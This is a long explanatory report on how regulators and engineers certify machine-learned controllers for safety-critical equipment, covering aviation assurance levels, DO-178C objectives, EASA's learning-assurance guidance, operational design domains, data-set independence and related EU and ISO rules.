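# Certifying AI systems that control safety-critical equipment

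## What certification asks, and why learned controllers are hard to certify

Certification is a formal decision by a public authority or accredited body that a product meets stated safety requirements for a stated use. Aircraft have needed certification for about a century, and trains, road vehicles and many industrial machines need either certification or a manufacturer's declaration. Regulators are now working out how to certify AI controllers, which are systems with a component that learned its behaviour from data, and whose output steers or moves physical equipment or directly shapes what an operator does. Aviation has gone furthest, but its work is unfinished. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the agency had still not answered the public comments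 on them in September 2026.

### From a hazard to an approval

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) analyse a hypothetical system of this kind. They wrote the report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but it is not FAA policy. The system keeps the aircraft's nose on the centre line of the runway as it slows down after touchdown. Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, photograph the runway. Each camera feeds a filter that rejects abnormal images and then a neural network, a program whose output depends on a large set of numbers (its weights) fixed during training. From each image, the network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line and the angle between its nose and that line. The flight management system uses the three pairs of values to calculate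 a correction, which it sends to the autopilot.

The hazard analysis starts with the function, steering, before considering the network. Steering can be lost, or it can be wrong without anyone noticing. The engineers asked how each failure would affect the aircraft, the crew and the passengers. They classed both as catastrophic, whether or not a human is ready to override the autopilot, because either might leave the aircraft unable to land safely. They then listed ways the network could contribute to these failures. Ordinary noise or tilt in an image might cause it to make errors, and the images might also change over time, for instance after someone recalibrates a camera.

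These failures lead to requirements. For example, the training data must include every known ordinary variation that could affect the output. The flight management system must also announce a failure when all three sets of values disagree for ten cycles in a row. Paul and colleagues added this check because a network cannot recognise when it has given a wrong answer to a normal-looking picture. The check can still miss errors, because three networks trained on similar pictures may make the same mistake at the same time and therefore agree.

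*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, European Rotorcraft Forum, September 2025) describes a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to the pilot. Cofer works for Collins, which is the applicant (the company that seeks approval and must supply the evidence), so the paper is partly the applicant's own account. Collins sent the FAA a white paper covering the network's design, intended operating conditions, training data and test results. The two sides then agreed which evidence would satisfy which existing rule, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved "issue paper".

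An issue paper settles how the applicant may show compliance, in this case with several technical standard orders (the FAA's minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment), but it does not authorize flight. Installing equipment in an aircraft requires a further approval, either a type certificate for a new aircraft design or a supplemental type certificate for a change to an existing one. Avionics News (2023) reported that Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera-based pilot aids, planned to sell its system under supplemental certificates for a selection of aircraft models. Such approvals take a long time. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, reported that the company hoped for approval by early 2025 for a system that points out other traffic to the pilot. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*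 cites EASA's AI programme manager as giving a later date, early 2026, for the possible certification of an AI-based traffic detector.

All of this is type approval, in which an authority examines the design before the first sale and issues a certificate covering every unit the company builds to that design. The European Union uses a version of this for cars, in which a national authority relies on tests by a technical service it has designated. For some other products, an accredited third party does the examination under state supervision. The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, for example, requires assessment by such a body for safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. The United States lets car makers certify themselves. The manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and the regulator can test vehicles afterwards and order a recall.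 Strictly speaking, this is not certification, because no outsider has to approve the vehicle before it goes on the road. Under type approval or third-party assessment, an outsider can reject weak evidence before the public bears the risk, whereas under self-certification the weakness may not be discovered until the product is in use.

### Assurance levels and the one-in-a-billion target

The worse a failure would be, the more evidence the applicant must provide. Aviation expresses this as a design assurance level, from A (the most demanding) to E. For large aeroplanes, system safety guidance also assigns a probability to each class of failure.

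| Level | Class of failure | Typical effect | Target per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| B | Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious injuries or a few deaths | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| C | Major | Reduced safety margin, higher crew workload | 1 in 100,000 |
| D | Minor | Slight effect, within the crew's normal abilities | 1 in 1,000, as a reference value |
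| E | No safety effect | None | None |

The figure of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours comes from a short calculation. Large aircraft once had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those were caused by aircraft systems. Regulators therefore set a ceiling for new designs of one system-caused accident per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred distinct ways to fail catastrophically and divided the ceiling among them. The target therefore applies to each failure condition separately, so the runway system would have to meet it once for lost steering and once for wrong steering. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The guidance for small aeroplanes is looser, allowing one failure per million flight hours for the simplest of them.

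Software fits this scheme awkwardly. A pump wears out at a rate engineers can measure, but a programming error is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. DO-178C, the standard that the FAA and EASA both accept for airborne software, therefore assigns software no failure rate. Instead, the assurance level sets how rigorous the work must be, and by convention level A rigour is considered good enough for a function with a one-in-a-billion target. A neural network does not fit that convention well, because it clearly has an error rate on ordinary inputs. Paul and colleagues list among their open problems how to state such a rate the way engineers state one for a sensor.

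Regulators have responded by starting with less critical functions. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA would at first accept no learned component at level A or B, and the FAA prefers to begin with narrow functions at about level D. The altitude adviser from Collins is a level D function, while the runway system is at level A, the most critical level.

### What conventional software certification takes for granted

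DO-178C requires a chain of written documents. Engineers state what the system must do, break each requirement into more detailed ones until a programmer can write code directly from them, and keep a record linking every requirement to its code and to a test. The tests cover invalid inputs and equipment faults as well as normal operation. Engineers then measure structural coverage, the share of the program that the tests actually ran. At level C the tests must reach every statement, at level B they must also take every decision both ways, and at level A they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the decision's outcome. Reviewers use coverage to look for unintended behaviour, because if no requirement-based test reaches a piece of code, either a test is missing or the code does something that nobody asked for.

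With a learned component, the chain breaks at the first link. The runway network is required to compute the angle between aircraft and runway when it receives a filtered image. In an ordinary program, the next layer of requirements would explain how, perhaps by finding the painted stripe and fitting a line to it. For the network, the next layer is the requirement about training data. The network learned its method in training, so reviewers can't read that method as a specification. The data requirement covers only *known* variations, so it omits any that nobody anticipated.

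Tracing fails for a related reason. The network that Paul and colleagues use is tiny. Its input is a picture reduced to 8 by 16 pixels, and it has roughly 2,300 adjustable numbers, counting the pixels as its first layer. Even so, no separate group of those numbers handles dusk or a worn centre line, because nearly every number contributes to nearly every answer. EASA (2026), in a paper for the civil aviation chiefs of Asia and the Pacific, concedes that it may be difficult to describe the behaviour of learned systems fully by passing requirements down from level to level.

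Coverage is affected worst, because a neural network can get a perfect score that is no evidence it works. The network's code is mostly one long run of multiplications and additions, and any input passes through all of it, so a single test case can give 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. The same test would give 100% for a network with random weights, which could not steer anything.

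Bezzecchi and colleagues say that a trained network's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, and that similar inputs will get consistent responses. The difficulty is knowing which other inputs a test result applies to. When a conventional program handles headings of ten and eleven degrees with the same few lines of code, a passed test at ten is good evidence that the program will work at eleven, and testers can inspect the code to confirm it. With a network, they have to argue from the data that the two cases are alike, and that argument gets weaker as the new case moves further from the tested ones.

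The aviation industry documented these problems early. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a statement of concerns written jointly with the European standards body EUROCAE (SAE AIR6988, EUROCAE ER-022), compared existing aerospace standards with the usual way of developing machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise its concerns, which include requirements and tracing, gaps in the training data, unintended behaviour that conventional tests may miss, results that designers and users cannot interpret, and the difficulty of joining a component with statistical error to equipment designed for exact values. The statement concluded that the traditional methods are not sufficient *on their own*. The existing standards still apply to the hardware and to the ordinary software around the network. Soudain similarly wrote in *EASA Concept Paper* (March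 2024) that existing methods are not adapted to learning processes. EASA's answer is "learning assurance", a set of planned checks on the data, the training and the trained model.

Conventional certification verifies a system's behaviour, but it also uses trace links and coverage measurement to catch what behavioural tests miss. Without them, assurance has to rely more on the tests. Some engineers still think the worry about learned controllers is overdone. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, a speaker named Ford argued that assurance needs no reinvention, since "we verify each feature by its behavior and its effect on system safety". On this view, a pilot cares whether the function works and gives a warning when it fails, not whether a neural network produced it. That is a fair description of the goal, but it leaves out part of the conventional method.

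### Frozen systems and systems that keep learning

The discussion so far concerns networks whose weights stay fixed after training. A system can also keep adjusting its weights in service. The FAA calls the first kind "learned" AI and the second "learning" AI. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA's 2024 roadmap reserves the first approvals for learned AI. EASA also began with models that developers train offline on labelled examples and then hold under configuration control.

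An approval covers one specific configuration. Under EASA's guidance, even changing the computer that runs the model calls for an analysis of which evidence still holds. A controller that rewrote its own weights in flight would no longer match its approved configuration after the first update. Retraining on the ground is less of a problem because it produces another frozen model to examine before release, but someone still has to work out how much of the old evidence applies to the new version.

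In June, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of the concept paper that extends its scope to reinforcement learning and to systems that may run with no human present. Reinforcement learning is a way of training a model by trial and error. It doesn't require the model to keep learning in service, since developers can freeze the result like any other trained model. A frozen controller can still go out of date because the traffic, the weather and the cameras around it keep changing.

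### Where confidence could come from

If nobody can read a network's logic, confidence in it must come from other sources. One is the record of how its developers built it, including where the data came from, how they trained the model, and who checked the work. Another is how the finished system behaves in tests. A third is the limits that other equipment imposes while the system runs, such as the disagreement check in the flight management system. Regulators weigh these differently. A joint SAE and EUROCAE group has been drafting a standard for machine learning in aircraft, and according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA objects that the draft focuses on the development process instead of on evaluating the deployed model.

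Each source of confidence is less reliable in novel conditions, meaning conditions that are absent from the training and test data or very rare in them. A development record can document only the data that someone thought to collect. A run-time limit works only if another device can detect that the network has gone wrong. The problem is worse for tests, as the runway images show. These images come from a flight simulator, and their makers sorted them into morning, afternoon, overcast and night. Paul and colleagues report how networks trained on each set performed on the others. Their squared error adds metres and degrees, so it is useful only for comparison. The network trained on morning images scored 2.3 on new morning images, 2.9 under overcast skies and 103 at night. Training on all four sets reduced the night error to 15.7, still more than four times the error in any other condition.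 The failure was easy to find because night images were available. A team with only daytime images would have measured errors between about one and five and could not have predicted the night failure from those results.

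## Stating what the system does and under which conditions

A certificate is a claim about a function, such as keeping the nose on the centre line after touchdown, within a stated set of conditions. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain (ODD). The certificate doesn't cover how the system performs outside the ODD. An authority could therefore still approve the runway network that failed at night, provided the approval covered only daytime landings. The applicant proposes the ODD, and so chooses how much it has to prove. To add night landings, it would have to collect night images, test the system at night and account for any failures there.

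### Writing an ODD

EASA requires applicants to define the operating conditions but prescribes no format. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format and applies it to PYCASX, a research system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Existing software relies on advice tables too large for certified avionics computers, so PYCASX compresses them into two neural networks, one that advises the pilot to climb or descend and one that advises a turn.

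Engineers first describe the system's intended function, including who uses it, what it does and what happens when it operates outside its specified conditions. For example, PYCASX issues a last-resort instruction when another aircraft is on a collision course, and the pilot checks that the manoeuvre is safe before flying it. From this description, the engineers list parameters under three headings (fixed scenery, environment and moving objects) and give each a range. They then revise the list using industry standards and expert review.

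EASA asks for this at two levels. The *operational domain* describes the conditions for the whole system, while the ODD describes them for the learned component alone. (The car industry uses "ODD" for the whole vehicle.) The two lists differ because a network receives only part of what the aircraft encounters, as some of the rows for PYCASX show.

| Parameter | Whole system | Network for climbing and descending |
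|---|---|---|
| Adverse weather | Excluded | Not listed |
| Other aircraft | Aeroplane that broadcasts its position | Aeroplane |
| Altitude | 10,000 to 66,000 ft for each aircraft | Difference of up to 10,000 ft either way |
| Vertical speed | Up to 5,000 ft per minute, up or down | The same |
| Time until the aircraft are too close | Not listed | 0 to 60 seconds |
| Pilot's reaction time | Not listed | 0 seconds |
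| GPS error | Not listed | None |

The network uses the difference in altitude, not the altitude itself. The limit on that difference follows from two other rows, since two aircraft that each move vertically toward the other at 5,000 feet per minute will close a gap of 10,000 feet in 60 seconds. The component's ODD can be wider than the system's domain, because training on a broader range of data may make the network more stable.

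The last two rows would have to change in a real application. Werner and colleagues assumed instant pilot reactions, as earlier research had, and set GPS error to zero because GPS is accurate and larger errors have uncommon causes, such as solar storms. Both simplifications are reasonable for a demonstration, but no pilot reacts in zero seconds, so every real flight falls outside this ODD if it is read literally.

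Each row also carries a qualifier, "include" or "exclude". "Include" means that the system must work at every value in the range, in every combination with the other included values. "Exclude" means that nobody may operate the system in that condition, or that it must be deactivated when the condition arises. In bad weather, the crew can often deactivate a system in time. But deactivating the runway system during the landing roll would itself cause a loss of steering, which its engineers classed as catastrophic. The applicant therefore has to say how early someone or something will notice that a limit is near, and what will take over.

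Forbidden combinations of values are harder to specify than ranges, because a table of ranges includes every combination of the values within them. The PYCASX table includes every altitude up to 66,000 feet together with every airspeed from 0 to 600 knots, so it includes flight at 60,000 feet and zero knots, which no aeroplane can sustain. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their format cannot express limits that depend on several parameters or on time. They suggest a formal modelling language, which would also let software check the specification for contradictions, though fewer of the people involved could read it.

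### Covering the combinations

Suppose the runway system's ODD has eight parameters: time of day, cloud, rain, runway surface, wear of the markings, crosswind, speed and camera tilt. If the testers pick four values of each, there are 4^8, or 65,536, combinations. At one simulated landing a minute, testing them all would take about 45 days, which is feasible. With sixteen parameters, there would be about 4.3 billion combinations, and testing them all at the same rate would take more than 8,000 years.

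Pairwise testing is the usual shortcut. Testers choose cases so that each value of each parameter appears at least once with each value of every other parameter. Eight parameters form 28 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, which makes 448 combinations to cover. Each test covers 28 of them, so at least 16 tests are necessary, and a few dozen are enough.

The saving depends on the assumption that every fault can be triggered by a single value or a pair of values. A network might handle any two of low sun, a wet runway and worn markings, but lose the line when all three occur together. Thirty tests can cover at most 1,680 of the 3,584 three-way combinations, so more than half would remain untested even if every pair had passed. The tests also leave out conditions that fall between the four chosen values.

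Even testing only pairs of conditions requires many images for each pair, because a network can be right about one image of a wet runway at dusk and wrong about the next. Stefani (2026) describes a "fundamental engineering gap" between an operational design domain (ODD), which is often just a list, and a practical demonstration that tests have covered it. EASA's guidance nevertheless requires applicants to show completeness.

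### Showing that the data fill the ODD

An operational design domain (ODD) is complete when it includes every condition that matters to safety, and a data set is complete when it covers every part of the ODD. A data set is representative when conditions appear in it about as often as they do in service, a distribution called the operational profile. Completeness and representativeness conflict when a condition is rare. If one landing in a thousand takes place in fog, a representative set of 20,000 images contains about 20 foggy ones, too few for training or testing. The applicant can collect more foggy images and then weight the test results by how often fog occurs in service, but this requires a reliable estimate of that frequency.

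To show completeness, the applicant labels each record with its value for every ODD parameter, including those the network never receives as a separate input. A camera image doesn't include a rain measurement, for example, so someone has to record the rain when they collect the image. The applicant then divides the ODD into cells, counts the records in each and fills the empty cells. Simulation can supply cases that are too rare or too dangerous to stage. Independent experts review the parameters, and a second data set from a similar use can reveal values that the first one lacks. EASA's proposed third issue, with a comment deadline of 12 August 2026, has counterparts to the existing objectives on ODD parameters and data verification.

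Representativeness matters because statistical claims about how well a network generalises assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones. EASA therefore wants the component's ODD to include distributions as well as ranges. Werner and colleagues added a column for distributions but filled it in only for parameters with a single value, because the others depend on data not yet collected. If the applicant copies the distribution from the collected data, those data will match the ODD even if they don't represent real service. The distribution has to come from another source, such as flight records or weather statistics.

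### Deriving an ODD from recorded data

Engineers can calculate the boundary from records of past operation instead of writing it by hand. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) explores this idea using an aircraft's flight envelope. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) offers a version that gives the same boundary whatever the order of the records. The second paper shares several authors with the PYCASX paper, so those two studies are not independent.

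Their method treats each record as a point with one coordinate per parameter.

1. Engineers label records as inside or outside the intended conditions, set some of the inside records aside for a later step, and merge near-duplicates among the rest.
2. The program centres a bell-shaped function, or kernel, on each remaining inside record. Its value at a new point is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance to the record measured in kernel widths. It equals 1 at the record and falls towards 0 further away.
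3. The spacing of the data sets the widths. In a dense region a kernel is about √(ln N) typical gaps wide, where N is the number of records, or 2.6 gaps for a thousand records. Isolated records get much narrower kernels.
4. The program combines the kernel values a₁, a₂ and so on into one score, 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…. Two kernels that each give 0.5 produce a score of 0.75.
5. If a point labelled as outside scores too high, the program shrinks the kernel that contributes most and repeats until every such point is below a chosen limit.
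6. The records set aside in the first step fix the threshold for membership. With a 10% budget, the threshold is set so that a future inside record has at most a 10% chance of falling below it. The guarantee holds only if future records resemble the ones set aside.

Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on shapes with known boundaries, using a thousand records for each. They scored each calculated region by dividing the area it shared with the true region by the total area the two covered. The method scored 0.855 on two separate discs and 0.775 on a banana-shaped region. The convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the points, scored 0.488 and 0.338 because it also includes empty space between or beside the data. In two dimensions, some standard statistical methods ranked points slightly better than the kernels. In five dimensions, with an arbitrary threshold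 of 0.5, the kernel region wrongly accepted 86% of outside points. When the team set the threshold from held-out records, the method excluded 94% to almost 100% of outside points across three test shapes, one of them five-dimensional.

The team then applied the method to the two collision-avoidance networks, using 622,110 records for vertical advice and 385,925 for horizontal advice, and compared the results with ODDs known from earlier research. More than 99% of the test points that the method accepted were inside the known ODDs. But with a 10% budget, it accepted only 59% of the inside test points in the vertical case and 46% in the horizontal case, because the records did not cover large parts of the known ODDs. In another trial, the team marked as forbidden the region where aircraft are within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. The convex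 hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points there. The kernel method accepted 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% when the team also supplied records from that region as forbidden points.

The method therefore errs mostly towards leaving conditions out, which is the safer direction. Its main limit is that it maps where data exist rather than where the system is safe, so a dangerous condition in the records stays inside the ODD unless someone labels it as outside. Christensen and colleagues have not tested the method with mislabelled records or with conditions that change between development and service, and they describe the result as one piece of evidence within a larger safety argument. The circularity problem is also worse here, because an ODD calculated from a data set will naturally look well covered by that data set. Werner and colleagues say it is unclear whether EASA would accept an ODD specified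 from collected data.

### ODDs for general AI systems

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes extending operational design domains (ODDs) to AI systems with no obvious physical setting, including models that handle text and images for many purposes. She draws on type certification in aviation, where authorities have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle for every use. She considers it equally unproductive to insist on first evaluating a general model for every conceivable task, and argues that developers should name an application and assess the model for that.

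Khlaaf defines the operating conditions by five categories instead of roads and weather: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, legally protected characteristics such as age or race, and the assets at stake. Assessors look for hazards in combinations of these and record them. In one of her examples, an undefined number is passed to the speed limit setting in a self-driving car's planning software and causes uncontrolled acceleration. The assessors rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, choose countermeasures, and then rate the hazard again.

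This is a useful way to search for hazards, but it is less precise than an aviation ODD. The category "human health" has no defined range, and a user can move a chatbot from cookery to medication in one sentence, so there is no clear boundary at which to stop the chatbot. Khlaaf's paper does not cover estimating likelihoods, and its hazard tables are illustrations rather than results from trials on a deployed system. The proposal does require a developer to state which uses an assessment covers, information that a general benchmark score does not provide.

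### Conditions that nobody listed

Under the format that Werner and colleagues adapted from the car industry, engineers assume that any parameter missing from the table has no effect on the system. Werner and colleagues add that the developer must validate this assumption, but developers cannot test a factor they have not thought of. For example, a crew might resurface part of a runway and leave a pale seam parallel to the centre line. If the time of day, weather, speed and wear of the markings are all within range, the landing is inside the operational design domain (ODD). But the network has never received an image like it, so its earlier test results may not apply.

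Competent teams leave out different things. The MLEAP research consortium wrote an ODD with six parameters for the same collision-avoidance task, while Werner and colleagues count 16 in theirs. The shorter list omits the type of aircraft, so it would admit helicopters. It also omits how fast the aircraft can turn, although turn rate may change the best advice.

Systematic searches can find some parameters missing from the list. Engineers can trace everything that affects a sensor's signal, or draw a diagram of every object in an encounter and its properties. For PYCASX, the diagram added one parameter, the pilot's reaction time, and an existing data set added none. The list may have been nearly complete by then, or the searches may have drawn on the same knowledge as the list. The kernel method cannot find missing parameters, because people choose its parameters before the calculation begins.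 It can find an unusual combination of speed and altitude, but it cannot find a seam in the asphalt, because none of its parameters describes one.

The practical response is to keep the ODD narrow and enforce its limits. If the runway system may operate only in daylight at six named airports, surveyors can photograph every runway and airport staff can report resurfacing. An unlisted factor could appear in fewer places, and people know those places better. Reducing the eight parameters in the earlier example from four values each to two would also cut the combinations from 65,536 to 256, few enough to test each one many times.

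Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) works best against hazards that vary with place, weather or time of day. It helps much less with a scratched lens, which can cause the network to make errors even at noon on a familiar runway. It also depends on detecting when the system leaves its ODD, and some parameters have no sensor to measure them in service. The PYCASX table requires zero GPS error for both aircraft, but the system gets its own position from GPS and the other aircraft's position from a broadcast that also relies on GPS. It has no other source of position to check either against.

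## Sign-off by checklist

After the applicant states the function and its operating conditions, someone must decide whether the evidence is sufficient. In aviation, the authority accepts a list of objectives in advance. The applicant produces evidence for each objective, and a responsible person signs for it. The authority approves the software once all items are closed or it has accepted any remaining defects. DO-178C is the established list for ordinary airborne software, and EASA is writing a comparable one for machine-learned components.

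### The objectives in DO-178C

DO-178C lists 71 objectives in ten tables, which run from planning through verification to liaison with the certification authority. Each row gives the objective, the assurance levels at which it applies and the document that must record the result. It also shows whether the check requires "independence", meaning that someone other than the author must do it.

| Level | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
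|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 |
| B | 69 | 18 |
| C | 62 | 5 |
| D | 26 | 2 |

Most of the increase in objectives comes between levels D and C. At level D, engineers test the program against its high-level requirements, and nobody has to review the code line by line or measure structural coverage. Level C requires both. Level A has only nine more objectives than level C, but six times as many checks need a second person.

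At levels A, B and C, one objective is that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. A programmer writes code for a requirement, and a reviewer compares the two, records the result and files a problem report for any mismatch. At levels A and B, the reviewer must be someone other than the programmer. A quality assurance engineer then checks that the review followed the agreed plan. At the end of the project, the company gives the authority a summary that explains how it met the objectives and lists the problems still open.

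The authority's staff usually sample these records instead of rereading them all. The FAA also authorises some company employees and consultants to make findings on its behalf. In Europe, a compliance verification engineer at an approved design organisation signs the compliance documents, and the organisation then declares compliance to EASA. The signature means that a named person examined the evidence and judged the objective met. The committee that wrote the list had already decided which objectives were needed.

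### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from system requirements to code, then up the right side through tests of larger and larger assemblies. EASA adds a second V for learning, making a W. The draft industry standard for machine learning in aircraft also uses a W.

1. Engineers assign requirements to the learned component, define its ODD, and collect and label data.
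2. They train the model.
3. They check the trained model against its requirements while it is still on the development computer. This is the middle peak of the W.
4. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, which has less memory and may store each weight less precisely. From here, the existing software and hardware standards apply.
5. They repeat the checks on the converted model, install it in the larger system and test the whole against the original requirements.

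The middle check helps engineers find the cause of an error. If the runway network estimated angles well after training but badly on the aircraft's computer, they would investigate the conversion before the training images. Engineers have to assess after integration whether the converted model still matches the trained one. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that testing the separate software and hardware items cannot establish this.

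### One objective, from wording to signature

In EASA's concept paper, Soudain numbers the objectives and, for many of them, describes the evidence that EASA expects to accept, called an "anticipated means of compliance". Under objective DM-06, the applicant must divide its data into three separate sets. Developers use the training set to adjust the model's weights and the validation set to compare versions of the model. They keep the test set for verification, both after training and after the model is converted for deployment.

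For the runway system, the company would start by giving EASA a plan for meeting each objective. It would then write its data requirements, including how independent the three data sets must be, and have experts review them. A data engineer would divide the images among the sets and record where each one went, so that someone else could reproduce the division. A verifier would check the sets against the requirements and file a report, and the compliance engineer would sign off based on that report.

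For safety-related uses, Soudain says the test set should share no data points with the other two. Ideally, it should consist of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, such as for conditions at the edge of the flight envelope. The images that Paul and colleagues used for the runway network all came from a simulator, so a reviewer would probably reject them as the only test data for a real aircraft.

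An applicant can meet the "no common data point" requirement and still have a poor test. Suppose a camera takes 30 pictures a second while the aircraft rolls at 60 metres a second, so successive pictures are two metres apart. If the engineer shuffles all the pictures and puts a fifth in the test set, the chance that both neighbours of a test picture are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The other 96% of test pictures have a near-copy among the pictures used for development, so the score mostly measures how well the network handles scenes it has already encountered.

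The usual remedy is to keep all the pictures from one landing in the same set. Keeping all the pictures from one airport together makes the test harder, because the network is then tested on runways that were not in its training data. The applicant chooses between these options when it writes its data requirements, so the strength of DM-06 depends on those requirements and on whether their reviewers understood the problem. Soudain suggests that EASA might accept some overlap between the sets for low-criticality uses.

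The test set can also lose its independence after the data is divided. If a model fails the test and the team retrains it and retests it on the same pictures, the team starts to select models that suit those pictures. A signature on the original division doesn't prevent this, so the plan also has to limit how often the team may use the test set.

Other objectives are harder to support with evidence. LM-04 requires a numerical bound on how much worse the model may perform in service than in development, and Soudain concedes that such bounds are often too loose to be useful for large networks. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announces the final report of MLEAP, a two-year project to find concrete means of compliance for learning assurance. The project's researchers concluded in interim work that assessors must decide case by case whether a data set is complete, usually with extensive expert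 judgement. A checklist item that looks like a measurement may therefore depend mainly on an expert's opinion.

### Aviation rules still in draft

The concept paper is only guidance, but EASA's proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, would give its general framework a legal basis. EASA presents the rules as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which the Act leaves aviation to apply through its own regulations. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the framework to the rules for each part of aviation. As of September, AVweb still described that proposal as forthcoming.

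According to Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway*, the proposed rules would keep EASA's early limits on criticality and on learning in service. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It argues that humans must remain the only decision-makers and that systems whose processing nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical work. Applied literally, the second demand would exclude most neural networks, including ones that outperform the method they replace.

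The proposed third issue of the concept paper goes further than the draft rules by extending to reinforcement learning and to systems that run with no human present. It also covers symbolic AI, in which people write the rules the program reasons with. EASA calls it the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. Until binding rules exist, applicants in Europe agree on special conditions with EASA for each project, using the concept paper as the starting point.

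The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee, formed in 2019, is writing the industry standard, which is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, says that the first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments and that the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. It missed that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and a separate report on reinforcement learning with a target of mid-2027. EASA has worried about the timetable because it wants the standard to support its own rules.

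Like EASA's early guidance, the first edition of the standard will cover only frozen models trained on labelled examples. Applicants can't use it if the hazard analysis puts the learned component above level C, so the runway system, which is at level A, couldn't be certified under it. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that the committee, which includes the regulators, has not agreed on any initial guidance for levels A and B.

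The committee treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or neither. The draft reconciles this with a neural network's statistical error by setting performance thresholds. If the requirement allows an angle error above half a degree in one image out of a thousand, a network that stays within that allowance is "correct". The hard questions are then whether that error rate is safe and whether the test images can show that the network meets it.

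### Machines and road vehicles

Makers of industrial machinery will face outside assessment earlier, from 20 January 2027, when the EU Machinery Regulation starts to apply. The regulation requires this assessment for learned safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and for machines with such systems built in. A camera system that stops a press when a hand enters the danger zone could be covered. An accredited organisation called a notified body must examine the design, assess the company's full quality system or verify the individual unit.

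The phrase "self-evolving" is ambiguous. It clearly covers a network that keeps learning in the factory. But if developers froze the network before sale, it evolved only during training, so a manufacturer could argue that the requirement doesn't apply. That reading would exempt most of the learned safety components that a cautious engineer would consider using.

The AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, treats an AI safety component as high-risk if the product containing it needs third-party assessment under certain EU product laws. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) aimed to simplify how these rules take effect and to amend the basic aviation regulation. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amended law moves the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August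 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

An assessor also needs detailed criteria. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes according to how well existing functional safety standards work for it. In Class I those standards are enough, in Class II engineers need extra methods, and in Class III nobody has identified adequate methods. The report contains no requirements that a company could claim to meet. ISO/IEC 22440, a series still in draft in 2025, is meant to supply requirements, guidance and worked examples.

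In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for cars. It supplements two older standards, one on hazards from malfunctions and one on hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design isn't good enough for the situation. An example of the second kind is a camera network that misses a pedestrian in low sun even though every part is working. The document covers data, training, verification and monitoring after release, and requires developers to argue that the result is acceptably safe. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a provisional ISO document that is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it.

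### The Collins cruise-level adviser

While EASA was writing general objectives, the FAA asked companies to bring it individual projects. Collins Aerospace chose its altitude adviser, a level D function, as a low-risk trial. The network does the work of an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, a poor suggestion should only waste fuel or time. Collins and the FAA could therefore work out what evidence to require without exposing passengers to much risk.

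Level D also does not require structural coverage or the review of code against detailed requirements, the two DO-178C checks that fit a neural network worst. The FAA and Collins could therefore concentrate on whether the function met its high-level requirements.

In the white paper that led to the issue paper, Collins explained where the training data came from, how engineers selected the data, and which tools and settings they used in training. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the test results covered accuracy, reliability and the specific criteria for the advice. The FAA held the network to the same standards as a conventional program and made no allowance for its being only one part of a larger software system.

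The network also has an advantage over the runway network because it replaces an existing algorithm, which engineers can in principle run to get a reference answer for any input. EASA recognises the difference, and Soudain allows the test data for such substitute models to come entirely from a high-fidelity model. No algorithm can supply the correct answer for every possible photograph of a runway, so engineers have to collect photographs and measure the aircraft's true position in each one.

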